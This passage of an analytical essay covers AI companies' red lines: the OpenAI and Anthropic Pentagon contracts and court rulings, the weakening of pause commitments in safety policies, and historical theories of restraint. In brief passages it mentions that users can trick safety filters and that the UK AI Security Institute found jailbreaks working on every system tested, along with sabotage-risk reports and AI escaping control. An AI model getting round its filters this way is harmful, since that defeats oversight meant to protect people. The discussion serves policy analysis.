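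The contract starts by letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". The clauses on weapons and high-stakes decisions add almost no limits, because they forbid only what existing rules already forbid. Some of those rules are the Pentagon's own. Its main directive on autonomous weapons requires testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment", but doesn't ban weapons that select their own targets.

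OpenAI says a later change in the law wouldn't matter, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for the weapons directive in the passage on testing, but the clause on human control refers to “law, regulation, or Department policy” without a date. Other parts of the contract may settle this.

The original surveillance clause was also weak. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* noted that the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, had told Congress in 2021 that it bought smartphone location data in bulk and thought it needed no warrant. The agency could argue that openly sold data isn't “private”, or that any internal rule makes the monitoring constrained. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, conceded that the company couldn't protect against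 an agency buying commercial data.

On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording that dealt with much of this. It bars deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, “including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information”. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA wouldn't use the service without a new agreement. The ban covers only “intentional” or “deliberate” surveillance, and officials might argue that collecting Americans' data during a search for foreigners is neither. But the new text is a real restriction, unlike the clause on weapons.

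The limit is also close to what Anthropic had asked for. According to New York Times reporting quoted by Transformer, the talks with Anthropic broke down over its demand for a binding promise not to use Claude to analyse bulk commercial data. If so, the Pentagon gave OpenAI in writing on 2 March much of what it had refused Anthropic three days earlier. Perhaps officials could accept the limit from a company that had first agreed to “all lawful purposes”. They may also have wanted to calm public criticism of OpenAI's deal, in which case Anthropic's refusal helped OpenAI get better terms.

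### What cloud-only deployment can enforce

OpenAI is right that it can enforce its limits better than Anthropic could. It relies more on technology than on contract clauses. Its models run on cloud servers, it controls the filters that check how people use them, and its engineers, who have security clearances, work alongside the government. By contrast, according to Lin's order, Anthropic handed over a finished model, couldn't see the Pentagon's requests, and couldn't change the model or shut it down afterwards.

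A filter can block a plainly forbidden request, and OpenAI could end the contract if it found a breach. The purpose of a request is harder to detect, because matching phone locations to names looks much the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or American protesters. Users can also often trick filters. According to Transformer, the UK's AI Security Institute found methods of doing so that worked on every system it tested.

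OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't provide. A drone that has lost its radio link would need one, but a model on a distant server could choose targets for weapons that stay connected. Cloud-only deployment therefore makes autonomous weapons less practical but doesn't rule them out.

Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts, asked what happens if OpenAI's filters block a lawful use. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon permits all lawful uses but also gives the company full discretion over the filters, and the published parts don't specify which term takes precedence.

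A document released in September 2026 suggests that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals from OpenAI. It calls for a model with “minimal refusal rates” (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and the document wasn't marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Another document shows that OpenAI agreed to some version of the contract on 6 February, three weeks before it announced its classified deal. OpenAI's denial is specific and may well be true, but neither side has produced the signed page, which would settle the matter.

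### Two courts on one designation

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Anthropic challenged one designation before Judge Lin in California and the other before the federal appeals court in Washington, where the second law requires such cases to be heard. In April, when the United States was at war with Iran, the Washington court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed the “relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company” against interfering in the military's choice of AI “during an active military conflict”, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

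Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. By then the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models, and it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's AI. Its remaining claim was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, which the memorandum based largely on the company's “increasingly hostile manner through the press”. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, in violation of the First Amendment. She entered final judgment and cancelled the designation (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026).

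On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic trains limits into Claude, and these limits had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, regardless of what the company had said about regulating AI.

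The two laws are worded differently, which explains part of the disagreement. The law in Lin's case covers the risk that an “adversary” may sabotage or subvert a system. The law in Katsas's case covers the risk that “any person” may sabotage a product, add harmful functions to it, take data from it or “otherwise manipulate” it. Katsas read “manipulate” to include openly limiting what a product will do, so for him the question was “*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it”, as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive acts by “nefarious actors”. CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, agrees with her. Her reading fits the list better, since the other items are things a saboteur or spy would do, though the phrase “any person” gives the majority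 some support.

The courts also described the facts differently. Lin found that the refusals at one health agency happened because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dispute over the foreign operation came from an unnamed Anthropic executive's comment to another supplier, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. Lin called the military usage policy a “purely contractual limit” that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. That makes a sudden shutdown by Anthropic hard to imagine, though a model can still refuse a task because of its training.

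If the Pentagon was worried that a supplier could interrupt an operation, OpenAI's agreement should have worried it more than Anthropic's. OpenAI runs the filters and models and can change them while the military is using them, whereas Anthropic could not do either.

### The government's argument

The government's general argument deserves more weight than its case against Anthropic in particular. The president and Congress are elected and answer to voters for how the country fights, while Amodei answers to his company's board and investors. If the law on buying Americans' data is too weak, Congress can change it. If Congress doesn't, a company that imposes a stricter rule on the military has decided a public question without a vote. The British government made much the same complaint about Apple.

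Supplier limits also pose a practical problem, because soldiers can't stop an operation to ask whether a use is allowed. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates this risk even if the supplier means no harm. If one company may set such terms, the makers of satellites, aircraft engines and radios may too, and commanders could end up not knowing which equipment will work for which mission.

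On this view, it makes no difference that the Pentagon may not want to do what Anthropic forbids, because it was defending its right to decide. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

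Anthropic accepts much of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, “not private companies, makes military decisions”, and offered to help it move to another supplier. The argument gives the government a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it could do. It doesn't follow that a company must sell on any terms, or that the government may try to ruin one that refuses. Hegseth went well beyond choosing a supplier when he told every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic, even on unrelated business. Lin struck that order down, and the Washington ruling concerned only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

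Parnell's assurance also leaves out the hardest case. He called mass surveillance of Americans illegal, but Amodei's example was a kind that is legal. A supplier's limit matters most where the law has a gap, but that is also where the supplier has the weakest claim to speak for the public. Anthropic declined to supply its own tools for the analysis, as Norbert Wiener declined to supply his paper, but it didn't try to stop the government from using other tools or asking another supplier.

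### After the refusal

After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon turned to other companies for AI. The seven it announced on 1 May included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. It is not publicly known whether any of them has helped with mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic told Lin's court that the measures taken over its refusal could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars if they stood. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which had both signed with the Pentagon, filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic. They acted in their personal capacities, and the brief put their position on the public record, which an internal letter would not have done.

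Anthropic could bear the consequences partly because the government still wanted its products, which gave it more bargaining power than a supplier with an ordinary product would have had. In April it announced Mythos, a model unusually good at cybersecurity, and news reports soon said that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) described officials defending the designation in May while working out how to adopt Mythos.

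The two rulings exclude Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain but not from the rest of the government. On 13 October it asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins completely, the Pentagon won't have to buy Claude with the two exceptions in place.

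## AI companies' promises to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to stop training or releasing AI models whenever its safeguards were inadequate for what the models could do. It did so because it thought competitors might not stop. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already allowed for that possibility in their own safety policies. At the time, the Pentagon was demanding that Anthropic give up another red line, its limits on military use. Anthropic kept those limits despite serious harm to the company.

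### How the promises work

A company that promises to pause names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and lists the safeguards a model with that ability needs. It promises to stop if a model has the ability and the safeguards aren't ready. Some companies promise to stop only the release, while others promise to stop training too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* treats these as separate commitments. The difference matters because thieves can steal an unreleased model, and the company's own staff may already be using it.

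In May 2025, Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make chemical or biological weapons, which was its threshold for requiring stronger safeguards. In one test, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic didn't conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule that out. It therefore applied these safeguards, called ASL-3, which included filters to block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic released the model without having to pause.

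Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed one of those safeguards. According to Anthropic's (2026) online version history, ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model. Anthropic called the revision minor, and perhaps it was, but because Anthropic writes the standard, it can always change the standard in order to meet it.

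Anthropic's policy required it to explain in writing how it had reduced the danger of a model pursuing goals of its own if that model could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but admitted that ruling it out was “becoming increasingly difficult” and that its judgement was more subjective than it liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later its new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement.

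### Anthropic's policy before and after

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still, in the company's words, “a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm” without adequate safeguards. Anthropic left that sentence out of version 3.0 (2026). By July it had revised the policy four more times, reaching version 3.4 (2026).

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
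|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic promises to halt | Whenever its safeguards fall behind its models | In two situations that depend on its competitors | In the same two; it “would strongly consider” pausing in others |
| If a rival is careless | It may loosen its rules only in an “extreme emergency” | It doesn't promise the strongest safeguards | As in 3.0 |
| Threshold for automating AI research | None | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | A model that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress that AI plausibly caused |
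| Reports on overall risk | No regular report | Every three to six months | The same, with every redaction disclosed |
| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting a trust | The same | The same |

The trust in the last row is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. Anthropic must consult the trust about changes to the policy but doesn't need its consent.

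Anthropic's new policy keeps part of the promise to halt, in an appendix on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. One careless competitor close behind would release Anthropic from both promises, much as the Hague promise about gas shells stopped applying in a war once a country that had not signed it joined. The old policy committed Anthropic to hold back without waiting for others. It now holds back only if the others do, which is the cautious way to play a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation works only if everyone cooperates.

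Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, or better ones, whatever other companies do. Earlier versions of its policy also required more capable models to have security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves, but Anthropic now only recommends this for the whole industry. The company also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model for that.

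In return, Anthropic tells outsiders more. Its roadmap lists dated safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than “hard commitments”. In February 2026, for example, it set a goal of building an internal system by January 2027 that is at least as good at defeating its own filters as all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October. The risk reports cover important unreleased models as well as public ones, and must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the explanation relies heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the trust must approve the report.

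Anthropic still mostly assesses itself. It must get an outside review only when a report on a highly capable model leaves out information readers need to judge the risk or, since April, when the trust asks for one. It has sometimes admitted failures. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had left basic techniques out of others, which might therefore have understated what its models could do.

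### Anthropic's reasons and the replies to them

Anthropic wrote that the danger from AI depends on what all developers do together. It argued that if it paused while others went on with weak safeguards, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the usual rival argument, applied to a future rival. Anthropic conceded that the situation “has not yet arisen” but said it was likely enough to prepare for. It kept those words in version 3.4.

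Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, gave another reason for it in a blog post. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to take very expensive precautions or pause, so its staff had an incentive not to admit it. The difficulty over Opus 4.6 makes this plausible. But letting outsiders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold could also remove the incentive.

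In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the Centre for the Governance of AI's blog, Williams and Freund say they disliked the change at first but came round to it. They point out that the old promise was less firm than it looked. In 2023 Anthropic had reserved the right to loosen its rules in an emergency, for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened this exception to cover any developer about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

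Williams and Freund also give the best argument against the change. The old promise made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and an actual pause would have shown governments that the danger was serious. A report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and then defends going ahead won't have the same effect. They add that other companies, many of which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, may weaken their promises without publishing more in exchange. They also argue that Anthropic's own reasoning should have led it to campaign harder for regulation. In June, Anthropic did propose, in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that governments be able to block dangerous releases.

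The harshest criticism came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, declared that Anthropic “is not a safe AI company”. It accused the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of having “quietly weakened its safety pledges”. The Center specifically cited the dropped promises to pause, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. They included Nobel laureates and safety researchers, but also people who want AI built as fast as possible.

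“Quietly” is an unfair description of the February change, since Anthropic (2026) announced it and explained its thinking the same day, but “weakened” is accurate. The statement is less useful for comparing companies, because it is about only one and its signatories don't claim that OpenAI or Google has promised more.

### The delay of November 2026

Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced a pause that its policy didn't obviously require. The company had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. According to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei said the company might wait longer if it hadn't made satisfactory progress by January.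 Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei also disclosed that the company had recently held back some releases until its filters improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model.

Anthropic had therefore dropped the wording and then, at least once, done what the old wording would have required. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic can fall some way behind without losing its influence, which weakens its case for abandoning the promise. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's share price rose about 7% when the market opened. Rumours of a breakthrough against encryption were also circulating that weekend, so the delay may not explain the rise.

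Outsiders can't easily confirm when the company would otherwise have started training. Anthropic has given METR and other outside evaluators access to its models similar to what employees have, so they may be able to check such claims in the future.

Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making later models more capable. He wants a law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer absurdly small. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement took off, so the waits would total 84 days. Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development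 Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI made this promise because it feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for safety precautions.

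OpenAI thus promised to stop competing if a rival was close to succeeding, whereas most later policies cite careless rivals as a reason to continue. But OpenAI decides whether a competitor is close enough to success, and safe enough, to help, and any company in a race can persuade itself that its rival falls short. OpenAI is not known to have offered to stand aside for any competitor.

OpenAI's more detailed promises are in its Preparedness Framework. Under the version it described in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with “High” capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with “Critical” capability needs them during development too. In that version OpenAI also added a competitor clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements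 on four conditions:

- It confirms rigorously that the risks have really changed.
- It acknowledges the adjustment publicly.
- It judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. The conditions are better than none, and the duty to announce the change is especially useful because reporters could then ask about it. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the third condition, and almost any company could claim to meet it once a more dangerous product was already on sale.

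In February 2025, Google DeepMind described the safeguards in its Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations for the industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It set no conditions for waiving them comparable to OpenAI's.

No company is known to have invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI has not made the public acknowledgement its clause requires, and in July 2026 Anthropic still described the situation it feared as hypothetical. Companies have little need for such a clause when they can replace the whole policy, as Anthropic did without ever using the clause it had widened in 2024.

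OpenAI's framework faced a harder test when the company classed its Astra model's cybersecurity ability as critical. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI stopped any development while it prepared the safeguards.

### Promises to governments

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. None of them was a promise to pause. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored each company's disclosures against these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

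Those figures measure what companies disclose, so a company that protected its models well but said nothing about it would score zero. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but a promise does little to reassure the public if nobody can see whether the company kept it.

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, sixteen companies, later twenty, promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Williams and Freund counted twelve companies with frameworks in early 2026. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments, but its new policy is hard to reconcile with them because it no longer promises that the company will stop whenever it can't contain the risks.

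In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company had specified the level of capability at which it would pause development. The scores depend on how the graders weighted their criteria, and they assess only the documents, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests.

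### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation. That is very little for a company like Anthropic, which raised more than $81 billion in its share sale, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent. A company may still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

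New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The legislators' original bill would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban.

The law can make a company's own promise enforceable. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, and in it the company promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. OpenAI decides what is acceptable and expects to update the document. It keeps practices that go beyond the law in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Breaking a voluntary promise therefore doesn't necessarily break the law.

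The European Union comes closest to requiring a halt. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its most serious risks acceptable, by criteria they set in advance. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind the code is binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to impose fines and restrict or withdraw a model. The Act's effect depends heavily on how its terms are defined. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI didn't report an incident involving the software library RubyGems, and suggests this may be partly because it is unclear which incidents companies must report.

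### Calls to slow down together

If each company fears pausing alone, the obvious remedy is to pause together. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, “Pacing the Frontier”, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei signed it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. In the statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. They didn't ask for a pause, as The Decoder pointed out, and they didn't promise one.

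In a September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the legislators behind three state AI laws went further and urged the companies to coordinate. They called this probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, which implied that their own laws wouldn't be enough.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps that month. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever its competitors did. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and the third was to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He warned that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. He also thought the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones.

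By early December, none of these appeals had produced a binding joint limit. The government prompted some of the year's clearest halts. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

In their written exceptions, the companies refer to other developers but never name a foreign state. Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0 mention developers with weak protections, who could be American or Chinese. Google, by contrast, defended dropping its weapons pledge by appealing to democracies' need to lead. The companies cite rivalry between states when they explain why AI development as a whole can't stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a complete pause “infeasible and undesirable”, partly because “we must not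 allow authoritarian states to build AI first”.

The two reasons call for different remedies. Congress could stop American companies from undercutting one another by imposing the same rules on all of them, but it can't bind a Chinese company working in China. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei doesn't think the Chinese threat rules out slowing down, because America has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. If he is right, American law could solve most of the problem of competition, which Anthropic gave as its reason in February.

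## Explanations for why some red lines survive

In one week of February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause and kept its limits on military use. It could have cited a rival as a reason to drop either one, so the rival argument alone can't explain which red lines last. Six explanations fit at least some of the cases, and each makes a prediction that other cases can contradict:

- Low value: people keep a red line when the thing it forbids is of little use to them. The line should break once the thing becomes useful.
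- Visible breach: people keep a line when others would notice them crossing it. Secret programmes should cross lines more often than open ones.
- Costly exit: people keep a line when dropping it would hurt them. Lines that their authors can rewrite alone should go first.
- State interest: a line lasts while the government wants the same restraint. It should fall when the government turns against it.
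- Independence from rivals: a line lasts when the reason for it is still good after a rival has crossed it. News of a rival's breach should change nothing.
- Other customers: a line lasts when the people it binds can earn their living elsewhere. A scientist with one possible employer, or a firm with one big customer, should give way.

### Schelling on binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the theory behind costly exit, which is that “the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself”. Suppose a man makes a large bet with a third person that he won't pay more than a certain price for a house. He can no longer afford to pay more, so a seller who knows about the bet must accept his price or lose the sale. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he saw this idea at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

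A messaging company that holds no keys to its users' messages has bound itself in much the same way, because it cannot decrypt them for the police. Apple was less tightly bound in 2016 because it could have written the software the FBI wanted.

Committing ourselves to restraint can also restrain a rival, depending on the payoffs. In the stag hunt table given earlier, if we irrevocably commit to restraint, the rival gets 4 by restraining itself and 3 by racing, so it holds back too. In the prisoner's dilemma it gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing, so it races and leaves us with 1, our worst result. There we would do better to commit to copying the rival. It would then get 3 for restraint and 2 for racing, but this works only if we can see what it is doing. A red line held regardless of what rivals do may therefore last longer but do less to restrain them. The Soviet biological programme,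 for example, grew after Nixon closed the American one.

Schelling recognised that two parties who commit themselves to opposing positions can miss a deal that would suit them both. This may have happened to Anthropic and the Pentagon. Hegseth had ordered the "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract and Amodei had publicly refused it, so one of them would have had to back down publicly to reach a deal. Hegseth's own negotiator still thought the two sides were very close.

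Critics doubt that public promises bind people this tightly. The political scientists Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders avoid making unambiguous threats, and that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said before. Google's experience supports them, since its reversal on weapons was front-page news but doesn't seem to have hurt the company much.

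### Legro on military habits

In *Cooperation under Fire*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro asked why some limits on warfare held in the Second World War while others collapsed. He compared limits on submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of cities, and the use of gas. The clarity of the law does not explain which limits lasted. The submarine rules were the clearest, but they began to collapse within months of the start of the war. Under a 1936 agreement, which Germany had accepted, a submarine had to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it. No comparable treaty limited bombing, yet Britain and Germany held off from bombing each other's cities until 1940. The ban on gas lasted the whole war in Europe.

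Legro's explanation is organisational culture, meaning the armed services' beliefs and customs about how to fight. The German navy had prepared its submarines to attack trade, while the British navy saw them mainly as support for its battle fleet and was slower to break the rules. The British air force believed that bombing the enemy's homeland could win a war, and Britain began bombing German industry in May 1940. Armies on both sides saw gas as foreign to their way of fighting and had neglected to prepare for it.

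The six explanations assume that a state or company has a single view of its interests, but the people who run a programme often want it to continue for reasons of their own. Biopreparat gave Soviet biologists money and a way to rebuild their field, and the Manhattan Project continued after there was no longer a German rival to justify it.

In 1998 Michael Desch argued that cultural explanations like Legro's can at best supplement realism, the theory that states act mainly on power and material interest. He thought most of the cases culturalists had chosen couldn't show which theory was better. In *Isms and Schisms* (Duffield, Farrell and colleagues, 1999), John Duffield replied that Desch applied a double standard, because he required cultural theories to succeed in their hardest cases but did not require the same of realism. Duffield's own hard cases were Germany and Japan. Leading realists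 had expected both to seek nuclear weapons after the Cold War, and neither had.

Duffield's reply is fair, but his examples are weaker than he suggests because both countries still had American protection. A realist can explain their restraint by the alliance, as most historians do for West Germany. Desch's complaint about cases that fit every theory also applies to much of the evidence on red lines.

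### Price and Tannenwald on taboos

Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, accept that armies were unprepared for gas warfare in 1939, but attribute this to law and public disgust, which had kept armies from adopting gas as an ordinary weapon. They also note that generals feared retaliation with gas more than retaliation with firebombs, which could do at least as much harm. They think fear of retaliation mattered, but that generals especially feared gas because a taboo had already set it apart from other weapons.

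Their best evidence comes from wars in which nobody could retaliate in kind. The United States didn't gas Japanese soldiers in the caves of the Pacific islands, where gas would have been very effective, and it didn't use nuclear weapons in Korea. Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* adds Britain's restraint in the Falklands War. These examples also count against the explanation that red lines survive when weapons have little military value, because military planners had often judged gas useful.

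The taboo against gas weapons owed much to accident. Delegates in 1899 accepted the ban on gas shells largely because they thought it unimportant. After the First World War, chemical companies seeking tariffs and gas warfare departments seeking budgets exaggerated what gas could do, which frightened the public into wanting it banned. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes pushed through a complete ban on using gas first, against the unanimous advice of an expert subcommittee. Other delegates went along partly because they thought the clause repeated earlier bans. The conference's treaty on gas never took effect, but the clause became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

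So the Hague declaration, which failed at Ypres, helped produce a ban that held in the next war. A table that scores each red line separately will not show this kind of effect.

The taboo on gas has been weaker outside Europe. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and argued that Ethiopians did not deserve to rank as a civilised nation. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s, but denied it until the last year of the war and even then endorsed the general rule against its use. Price and Tannenwald take the denial as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger. It may also show that Iraq expected trouble if it admitted using gas.

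Other researchers have tested the nuclear taboo with public surveys. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that Americans were only weakly averse to using nuclear weapons and judged them mainly by whether they would work. In experiments in the United States and India described in Lawfare, between 37% and 54% of respondents supported a nuclear attack, even when a foreign country carried it out, though none of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review essay, calls this survey evidence impressive but contested and objects to the theory behind it. A practical objection is that survey respondents don't have to order the attack themselves.

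Dolan's criticism is more relevant to rivalry. Dolan's *Unthinkable and Tragic* (2013) argues that a taboo restrains people much less when it conflicts with another duty. His example is General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, who proposed using gas against the Japanese in 1945. The rival argument creates this conflict because it presents crossing the line as a duty to one's own soldiers or to democracy. Haber used it when he said gas could shorten the war, and Google's executives used a milder version in 2025.

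Price and Tannenwald wrote about the use of weapons, whereas most scientists' red lines concern making them. The nuclear taboo coexisted with the production of tens of thousands of warheads. However, Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* attributes that taboo partly to a worldwide grassroots movement, and physicists such as the Göttingen Eighteen encouraged the movement in their own countries. A refusal that doesn't stop a weapon from being built may still make leaders more reluctant to use it, though nobody has found a way to measure how much.

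### Fourteen cases compared

The last column gives the explanation that each case best supports. A red line that failed can also support an explanation. For example, a line broken in secret is evidence for the visible-breach explanation.

| Red line | Form | Pressure | Wording stayed | Conduct matched | Feared outcome avoided | Explanation favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
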